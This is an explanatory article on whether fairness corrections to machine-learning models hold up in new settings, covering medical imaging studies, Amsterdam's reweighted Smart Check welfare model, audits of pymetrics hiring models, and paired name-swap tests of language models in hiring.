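The weighted rates would match in the invented case, but in the real data they still differed for three of the 27 categories of skin condition. The researchers then balanced the patients by condition as well and found that the photos differed too. For example, older women with one common skin growth had a median of three photos each in the US and five in Colombia. The Colombian patients were also older, so all three parts of the data had shifted.

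The same kind of test can indicate whether a fairness result should hold at another hospital, because each fairness measure depends on a different part of the data staying the same.

| Measure | Carries over if this is the same at both hospitals |
|---|---|
| Overall error rate | How likely each answer is, given the model's inputs |
| Demographic parity gap | The inputs within each demographic group |
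| Equalised odds gap | The inputs within each group, among patients with the same diagnosis |

Asiaee and Aryan use the assumption in the last row to prove that equalised odds still holds when disease rates change. The skin data did not satisfy any of the three assumptions.

These tests can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. They can miss a real shift when there are few patients, or when the shift doesn't change the averages they compare. They also need diagnosed cases from the new hospital and a correct diagram, and Schrouff and colleagues describe their own diagrams as purely illustrative.

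### Several shifts at once

In the second case, the researchers predicted which intensive care patients would stay more than three days, using records from the first 24 hours. They trained the model on 80% of 17,641 patients from a Boston hospital's general units, then tested it on another 10% of them and on 10,442 patients from the hospital's specialist heart units. The best and worst age groups differed in accuracy by about seven percentage points in both places, so a developer who saw only the size of the gap would have missed a change in the pattern. Patients aged 45–64 got worse predictions than others in the general units but better ones in the heart units.

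Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's outputs to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units, which cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. But in the heart units, where the patients were new to the model, the same correction made it less fair, raising the equalised odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points.

The tests found shifts in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. The reason for a patient's admission probably explains all of these shifts, since it affects nearly everything in the record, but the model had no access to it.

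Many methods for keeping a model accurate or fair in a new place assume that only one part of the data changes. One approach reweights the original patients to resemble the new ones. For the skin model, this could match the ages of the older Colombian population, but the data on older patients would still reflect American disease rates and American photos. Another approach estimates the new disease rates from the model's outputs, assuming that patients with the same condition still look the same. If the number of photos per patient has changed, the estimate can wrongly show a change in disease rates.

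A third approach uses only features that satisfy the conditions in the table. It can't handle a direct change in disease rates, and in the intensive care example it would have left the model with no features. The remaining options, mostly outside the training algorithm, are collecting data early from the places where the model will run, retraining the model for each site, or choosing a task where unfair errors would do less harm.

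### Synthetic images as counter-evidence

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) obtained better results with data augmentation in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on real medical images. They could specify the diagnosis for the generated images and, in some experiments, the sex or hospital as well. They then trained diagnostic models on the generated images, usually mixed with real ones, and tested these models on real patients from elsewhere.

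| Field | Images from the new site used in training | Performance at the new site | Gap between the sexes at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer cells in lymph nodes | None | Accuracy up 48.5% | Not measured |
| Chest X-rays | None | Average AUC up 5.2% | Down 44.6% |
| Skin conditions | Yes, without diagnoses | Detection of high-risk conditions up 63.5% | 7.5 times smaller |

The size of the gains depends on the baseline model. In the lymph node experiment, the baseline had no augmentation. Adding synthetic images to ordinary colour changes raised accuracy by only 3.2% over colour changes alone. Hospitals stain their samples differently, so simple colour changes already dealt with most of the problem.

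For the skin result, the researchers deliberately made the task difficult by cutting the training data to at most 100 examples from the less common sex. That was the more common sex in the Australian test data, so a method that helped it had a large effect. The X-ray result is more impressive in one way, because neither the diffusion model nor the diagnostic model was trained on images from the new site. The best diagnostic model there was trained only on synthetic images.

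Ktena and colleagues show that one kind of training can improve fairness both where a model was trained and elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the finding that fairness at the training site is a poor guide to fairness at other sites. They compared the method with other augmentations, oversampling and a loss designed for unbalanced data, but not with Group DRO or DANN. The external X-rays had no race labels and the external skin images had no skin tone labels, so the experiments can't show whether the method narrowed racial or skin tone gaps at a new site.

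Synthetic images also need checking, since dermatologists judged only about half of a sample of synthetic skin images good enough to diagnose from. Ktena and colleagues warn that a diffusion model can reproduce the biases in its training data, and they recommend using synthetic images in addition to collecting real ones.

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) later extended the X-ray result to more collections in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models with Finely-Controllable Synthetic Data*. They generated 565,154 X-rays from Boston reports, rewriting each report's description of the patient to cover every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Training on these images first and then on real ones raised AUC by 6.5% on average over five collections, compared with 2.7% for mixing the two.

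The gap in false "no finding" rates between the best and worst groups fell by 19.3% on average but was still very large. On the Spanish collection, the gap between groups defined by sex and age fell from 60 percentage points to 49, but their gap in AUC grew by 6.8%. Moroianu and colleagues used software to extract the diagnoses from written reports, so wrong labels could explain some of the measured gap.

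Other methods have also reduced gaps outside the original hospital. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports the largest reductions, on both familiar and external X-rays, from retraining with boosted decision trees and active learning, in which the developer selects the most useful examples to label. These results suggest that fairness methods can transfer, but a developer can't assume they will without testing on patients from the new site.

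### Foundation models and prospective tests

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has pretrained on a broad collection of data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one such model on five chest X-ray collections. The model underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps between groups were consistently larger than those of radiologists.

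Foundation models can also learn spurious features that have nothing to do with demographics. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Such a model would be useless for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) found that classifiers built on frozen medical foundation models still relied on drains.

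Kina and Petersen's repair adjusts the model's scores separately for images with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both. They tested it on an ordinary network that had learned to rely on drains. When the healthy patients had drains and the ill ones did not, the network's AUC was 0.23, much worse than guessing. The adjustment raised this to 0.73. But when only the ill patients had drains, it lowered the AUC from 0.995 to about 0.73. The network had therefore learned something about the lungs as well as the drains. The method needs to know whether each new image shows a drain, and they tested it on small sets of images from the same collections they had used for training.

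Prospective tests, which fix the method in advance and then follow new patients, are much rarer than tests on old records. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 studies tested a model on data from a centre that had not contributed to its training, and accuracy on that data fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven of the 78 compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and none prospectively validated a method for making a model fairer.

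## A field trial: Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model

Amsterdam corrected a model for bias, used it on new cases and measured the bias again, which those ultrasound studies had not done. The model, called Smart Check, screened applications for welfare benefits.

Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). That same year, it emerged that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, had been falsely accused. Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing debt more than catching fraudsters, since people who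 are overpaid have to return the money.

### How Smart Check selected applications

Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city designed Smart Check to take over the first step. It was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its features, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. None explicitly recorded gender, nationality or any other protected characteristic, and the city tried to avoid stand-ins such as postal codes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

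The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation that analysed the model with the city's help, points out that these cases were unlike the usual caseload. Staff had labelled more than half of them worth investigating, but flagged only about 7% of cases in normal practice. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

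| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes.

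The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that an investigation without cause harms the applicant, so each group should bear the same burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's flags rather than the effect on vulnerable groups. An office can also calculate the false positive share from the flagged applications alone, though the measure changes with the share of positive cases.

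### The first test and the reweighting

The city first tested the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

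Unusually, the city ran the same check on its caseworkers. They leaned the other way, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other cases, they gave Western applicants less weight and non-Western applicants more. These directions match a standard method by Kamiran and Calders, which Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out:

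$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}.$$

The weight is how common a combination would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Take 1,000 invented training cases:

| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 1.12 | 336 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.88 | 264 |
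| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 0.86 | 224 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 1.26 | 176 |

Before weighting, 50% of Western cases and 65% of non-Western cases were worth investigating. After weighting, 56% of each group were, so nationality no longer helped to predict the label.

Smart Check didn't have nationality as an input, so the new weights could only work through features that correlate with it. If non-Western applicants tended to have more addresses on file, for example, the reweighted model would score a long list of addresses as less suspicious for everyone. The correction could then go wrong if the link between addresses and nationality were different among new applicants.

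After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share in the city's tests. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the team could continue because the model was fair.

Men were still as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The larger gap is unsurprising, because flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often, and equalising the false positive share meant flagging more Dutch applicants on weaker evidence. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, but that is too strong, because the gaps can narrow together under the impossibility theorem.

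Reweighting also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The rate for full-time parents was already higher under the original model. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

Ionescu and colleagues measured which groups this kind of reweighting harms in 3,000 rounds of simulation. In one setting, 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority were positive cases. Reweighting lowered the minority's selection rate from 12.6% to 11.1% and raised the majority's from 8.5% to about 9%. The share of the minority's positive cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, yet overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. With a decision tree, the two groups had almost equal miss rates before reweighting and differed by 4.3 percentage points afterward. The method can overshoot because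 it calculates the weights from the training labels, not from the gap in errors that the developer wants to close. However, the simulated models did have group membership as an input, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about Smart Check.

### The live pilot

Between June and August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table shows which groups were wrongly flagged more often at each stage.

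| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model, tests | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, tests | Nearly equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main purpose. Investigations rose, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the project finally ended in the autumn of 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

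### What could have reversed the bias

The rise in investigations is easier to explain than the reversal. A score of 0.56 can overstate the chance that an application is worth investigating if such applications are rarer than in the training data. Suppose half the training cases were worth investigating, the scores were accurate for that mix, and only 7% of new applications were worth investigating. The odds implied by every score would then be about 13 times too high, and an application with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. To flag only applications with a true chance above 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

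Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low, because the pilot produced many more false positives than false negatives. That ratio is weaker evidence than the rise in investigations, because staff may not have checked the unflagged applications for false negatives.

A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, including wrongful ones, but it does not readily explain why the bias changed direction, because Dutch and non-Dutch applicants faced the same cut-off. Raising the cut-off can reverse a gap only if one group has more scores just above the old cut-off and the other has more scores far above it. The city's totals at a single cut-off aren't enough to tell whether the scores were distributed this way.

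The applicants may have changed. The first test covered 11 months, and the pilot covered only three, more than a year later. But a change in the share of applications worth investigating looks unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the original model's figures, dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that needed no investigation, which was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. If reweighting had made the false positive shares exactly equal for applications with that mix, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If the share worth investigating then fell to 10% in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the original bias would return, with non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged nearly a third more often. If 10% of Dutch applications were worth investigating,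 Dutch applicants would come out worse only if more than 32% of non-Dutch applications were.

A change in the *kinds* of people applying could have reversed the bias more easily, because the correction relied on features that stood in for nationality. If those features no longer distinguished the groups in the same way, the model's error rates would have changed too. Tests like those of Schrouff and colleagues could check for this by comparing the features of earlier and later applicants, but they need individual records, and the city released only totals.

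Small numbers may also have contributed to the gap between women and men. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, or 98 women compared with 80 men. That difference of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the difference would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be a poor explanation. Testing this requires only the size of each group and the number of people wrongly flagged in it.

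Subjective labels are harder to rule out. A flag counts as wrong only when a staff member decides that the application did not deserve investigation. Experts in the first test knew that their decisions would not affect applicants, whereas decisions in the pilot had consequences. If staff became more willing to clear Dutch applicants and women, those groups' false positive shares would have risen even if the model had flagged the same people. The city could have separated changes in the model's errors from changes in staff judgement by asking two people to assess the same sample of applications independently, without telling them the applicants' nationality or sex.

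Correcting only for nationality explains part of what went wrong. The gap for parents widened when the developers reweighted the model, before the pilot, so the reweighting is the likely cause. But overcorrecting for nationality can't fully explain why the bias shifted from men to women. In testing, the bias against men was about the same after reweighting as before, and the bias against women appeared only in use. Unless the difference between the sexes was chance, something about the applicants or the labels probably changed as well.

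### Gaps in the evidence

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests and city staff ran them. The journalists received confusion matrices for groups defined by sex, age, nationality and parenthood. This arrangement allowed much more scrutiny than most public models receive, but outsiders had to trust the city's numbers. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

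A more serious problem is that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same, but small differences matter when the claim is that two groups have nearly equal error shares.

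The pilot also had no comparison group. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody knows which of the same applicants they would have flagged. The Pulitzer Center's article, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city planned for staff to check the applications that the model labelled worth investigating. That would explain how a person could be involved without providing an independent comparison. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have shown whether the model was more or less biased than they were that summer.

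### The city, its critics and the model's defenders

Before the pilot, the city stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also stressed that the model's output would be only advisory. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. These safeguards protect people from automatic rejection but not from unnecessary investigation, the harm the city had chosen to measure.

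After the pilot, the team asked for more time, and De Koning suggested another 12 months of testing, although he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a model with such a large bias. The city had not turned against algorithms in general. The executive argued in a letter to the city's audit office, written between the pilot and its cancellation, that well-designed algorithms can reduce bias and that a ban would be undesirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

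The Participation Council, a committee that includes people on benefits, had opposed the project from the start. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024) describes the council's input as valuable, and the council persuaded the city to drop some features, including age. But in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. It argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that would apply even if the model had treated every group equally.

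Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by migration background could leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, or to such women in particular neighbourhoods. The published results can't confirm this, because they cover one attribute at a time. His deeper objection was that the city should not use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do. Amnesty International now takes a similar position. It wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms and public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026).

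Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, has defended the attempt, pointing out that cancelling it meant returning to caseworkers who have biases of their own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. The city's figures give their argument some support, since caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch applicants, as the model was in the pilot. Without a comparison group, nobody can say which was worse. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

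## Hiring records: models checked for bias before use

Amsterdam tested its model on people who had applied to the city. pymetrics, a US company that sold screening models to large employers, tested each model on people who had played its assessment games, often for other jobs. Under its standard process, a model had to pass this test before any employer could use it. Outside researchers have since examined the code behind the test and the models' recommendations about real applicants, so the test can be compared with what happened afterwards.

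### How pymetrics built and tested a model

Applicants played 12 short online games, or 16 for some jobs. One game, which involves popping balloons, was a measure of willingness to take risks. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe a version of the system that turned each person's play into 64 features. It used three sets of players for each model:

- The "in group" was 50 to 100 of the employer's current staff who did the job well.
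- The "out group" was a sample of past players who stood in for likely applicants.
- The bias set was usually more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group.

pymetrics trained a model to tell the in group from the out group, so a high score meant that an applicant played like the employer's good staff. It then ran the model on the bias set and calculated the impact ratio of the least recommended group. If this was below 0.8 for race or gender, the software searched for another combination of features that predicted well enough and met the four-fifths rule. The final model had to pass at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. If no combination passed, staff could go back to the employer and reconsider which employees counted as good performers.

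The model never received anyone's race or gender. That information was used only to choose among candidate models, so the repair worked by dropping or replacing features that separated the groups *in the bias set*.

### The 2020 code audit

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues at Northeastern University audited this process in summer 2020. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* reports that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and kept demographic data out of training. The researchers also tried to trick the system into approving a biased model by supplying doctored in-groups, including some with too many White men. The search either found no acceptable model or found one that passed.

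Missing data was a subtler risk. About a quarter of the players in the bias set the auditors examined were missing data for at least one feature, and Black players were missing more than others. pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players, which could misrepresent a group that plays differently. The auditors refilled the gaps with six other methods, and the model they were testing still passed at all but very strict cut-offs.

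Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit and that its process produced models that met the four-fifths rule. That conclusion holds for the bias set. The attacks changed the employees whom the model learned to imitate but not the bias set, so they could not test what would happen if applicants differed from the people in it. The auditors raised this problem themselves, noting that the bias set contained only people who had chosen to report their race and gender, and that it reflected the jobs and places for which pymetrics had worked before. They were somewhat reassured by company data showing that its players came from 191 countries and many occupations.

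The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games predicted job performance, and they could not vouch for models customised for particular employers. They also did not audit the annual back-tests, in which pymetrics said it rechecked models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. The university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings, and they kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix problems. Four pymetrics employees co-wrote the later conference paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The narrow scope seems a more important limitation than the payment.

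### How pooled figures can hide a gap

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the models in use. pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Each application had a score between 0 and 1, and they counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They treated applications that weren't recommended as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and employers were unlikely to read them all.

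Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The paper reports 0.84, apparently because it averages the ratios for individual positions, but both figures are above 0.8. In an earlier study, researchers at pymetrics also pooled their data and found no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

Pooling can make large gaps disappear, as in this invented example with two jobs and 100 applicants from each group for each job.

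| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Second job | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, even though the totals are identical. An applicant from group B who wants the second job doesn't benefit from group B being favored for the first.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups that exists in neither job. Suppose 80% of applicants from every group are recommended for one job and 20% for another. If four-fifths of group A apply for the second job and four-fifths of group B apply for the first, the pooled rates are 32% for group A and 68% for group B.

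The US guidelines therefore assess each job separately, although the official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge data across jobs and employers.

### What the position-by-position figures show

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates was statistically significant. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

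With hundreds of positions, some differences will pass an ordinary significance test by luck. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of positions that had no real difference, 772 such positions would produce about 39 false alarms. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place $k$ with

$$0.05 \times \frac{k}{m},$$

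where $m$ is the number of tests. It finds the last p-value that falls within its limit and accepts that result and every one ranked above it. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count as significant. Without the correction, the fourth would count too. The procedure aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the accepted results on average.

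The table gives the results before and after this correction.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
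| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The corrected figures are the safer estimate of how common the problem was. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may still matter to a regulator who investigates a single employer and so runs only one test.

Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact against them, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Asian applicants sent 115,317 applications to the 47 positions with adverse impact against them, and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one. If the models had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most selected group in each position, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. That is about 29 more recommendations per 100 applications to the affected positions for Black applicants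 and 25 more for Asian applicants, so these positions failed the rule by more than a small margin.

Gaps between groups are also easier to detect in positions with many applicants. If a model recommends 50% of one group and 35% of another, the difference is far from statistically significant with 20 applicants in each group but clearly significant with 200. This probably helps explain why a tenth of the positions accounted for a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Some positions with fewer applicants may have had equally large gaps that the test could not detect.

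Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains the pooled result with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Some such cancelling may have occurred, but dilution probably mattered more, since only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants. A 29-point shortfall on a quarter of Black applicants' applications averages about 7 points across all of them. Subtracting 7 points from a selection rate of around 60% still leaves an impact ratio of about 0.88.

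### Why a model might pass first and fail later

Pooling explains why the company's published study found no problem, but not why individual models failed after each had passed its own test. Bommasani and colleagues do not know the cause, so the explanations here are inferences.

Most likely, the applicants for a particular job differed from the people in the bias set. An impact ratio carries over to a new population if the distribution of features within each group stays the same, which is the condition Schrouff and colleagues give for demographic parity. Suppose groups A and B have the same bell-shaped distribution of scores in the bias set, and the model recommends the top half of each. A bank then advertises a job that attracts typical members of group B, but the applicants from group A score on average half a standard deviation higher than their group did in the bias set. The model recommends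 69% of group A's applicants and 50% of group B's, so the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.72 without any change to the model.

The records contain two hints of such a difference. pymetrics usually set the cut-off at the 50th percentile, so if the percentiles came from its past players, a model should have recommended about half of a similar population. In use, the models recommended an average of 58% of applicants per position. The company also used only 555 models for the 1,746 positions, and 42 models served more than one employer. A model that suited the applicants for one position could therefore have been reused for a position that attracted different people.

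A model that only narrowly passes the bias check is more likely to fail on real applicants. For example, a model that recommends 50% of one group in the bias set and 41% of another has an impact ratio of 0.82. If the second group's rate drops to 39% among real applicants while the first group's stays at 50%, the ratio falls to 0.78 and the model fails.

The search could make the test results too optimistic, because it tries many combinations of features on the same people and keeps one that passes. This effect is probably small. With 10,000 people split equally among five racial groups, chance would typically move a ratio near 0.8 by only about 0.03, which would matter mainly for models that barely passed.

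Some models may never have been checked with the standard test. The auditors found that one of the seven completed projects they examined used code heavily modified for the client. Employers could also ask pymetrics to replace the four-fifths rule with another criterion. The audit provides no evidence about models built before 2020.

In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She adds that the models learned from each firm's current employees, who probably weren't very diverse. The audit gives some support to the first idea, because the distribution of a game feature in the bias set differed significantly between two racial groups in 18% or 33% of comparisons, depending on the statistical test. These ideas explain why a model would tend to favour one group, but not why the check missed it, unless the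 proxies were stronger among real applicants than in the bias set.

Back-testing should have caught many of these failures, but it requires knowing the race of real applicants, and employers could prevent pymetrics from collecting that data. The study combines each position's applications over time, so it can't show whether the company found and replaced failing models.

Someone with access to the models could test the main explanation by rerunning each failing model on the data originally used to check it for bias. If the model still passed, the difference would have to come from the applicants. If it failed, the problem would be in the original check or a later change to the model.

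### Repeated rejection by the same vendor

Testing one model at a time also doesn't show what happens to people who apply for several jobs. pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so when someone applied for a second job, a different model often scored the same results.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would have been. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected by all ten. Bommasani and colleagues also used the actual rejection rate for each position and still found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

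They then asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 people. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models. But in simulations where people applied to randomly selected plausible positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had made independent decisions.

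This pattern alone doesn't show that the models were wrong. Accurate models would also tend to reject the same weak candidates, and the researchers had no separate measure of how well anyone could do the job.

### What the findings do not establish

Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore underestimated the total harm, because they could not count affected applicants who had not reported their race, or test positions where too few applicants had. This reasoning is sound for the number of people and positions affected, but their estimate of the share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race scored differently from those who didn't.

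The study also does not compare the tools with other ways of screening applicants, so its records cannot establish Stanford HAI's claim, in its summary, that the tools increase racial bias. Nobody knows whom the same employers would have rejected without the tools. Bana says in the interview that the paper contains no causal evidence. She advises employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage and see how they do, which would provide some evidence about job performance.

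Adverse impact also does not prove that an employer broke the law. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find illegal discrimination. Courts give more weight to statistical significance, and they must first decide which population to compare with the people selected. An employer can then defend a test by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, but a less discriminatory alternative can weaken that defence. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, describes the underlying question as whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues could not answer that question or tell whether pymetrics could have built a fairer model that worked as well.

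Many of the positions may not have been subject to US law. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, more than half had no country on record, and the most common city was London.

pymetrics allowed the researchers to publish without its approval, apart from a 30-day review to remove confidential information. The agreement also let the company start fixing any problems before publication and have its efforts described in the paper, which mentions none. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from *Fortune*, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

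## Language models in hiring and investment tests

pymetrics trained its models on the play of an employer's own staff. An employer can now skip that step by giving a résumé to a general-purpose language model and asking whether to interview the applicant. The employer has no training data to reweight, so the simplest repair is a written instruction not to discriminate. To check whether it works, researchers mostly use paired tests.

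### How a paired test works

A paired test gives a model the same application twice with one detail changed, usually the name, and compares the two decisions. Counterfactual data augmentation makes the same kind of swap during training. Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) built 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job adverts. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models answered yes or no to whether a candidate should be offered a phone interview.

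Only the pairs with two different answers reveal an effect. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap in acceptance rates was

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.12\%.$$

If names made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements would split 698 each way, give or take 37, so chance can't explain the result. In the field experiment that Gao, Jiang and Yan copied, human recruiters at large US companies had a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

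Since nothing else differs within a pair, the name must have caused the gap. The pymetrics records can't support such a conclusion, because real applicants from different groups also played the games differently. It is less clear what a model infers from a name, because names also suggest education, income and citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026).

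A model can pass a paired test and still select groups at very different rates, because real applicants differ in more than their names. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary prediction models, using census and COMPAS records. Correcting the decisions that depended on protected characteristics raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to legal parity. Features that counted as merit, such as education and working hours in the census data, also carried information about group membership.

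The result also depends on how selective the model is. A candidate's name can change the decision only in borderline cases, so a test in which nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails can hide a preference. Most tests also cover only a single decision in a single setting. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tries to address this limitation by having models work through several steps as agents. None of these tests measures how a recruiter would use the model's advice.

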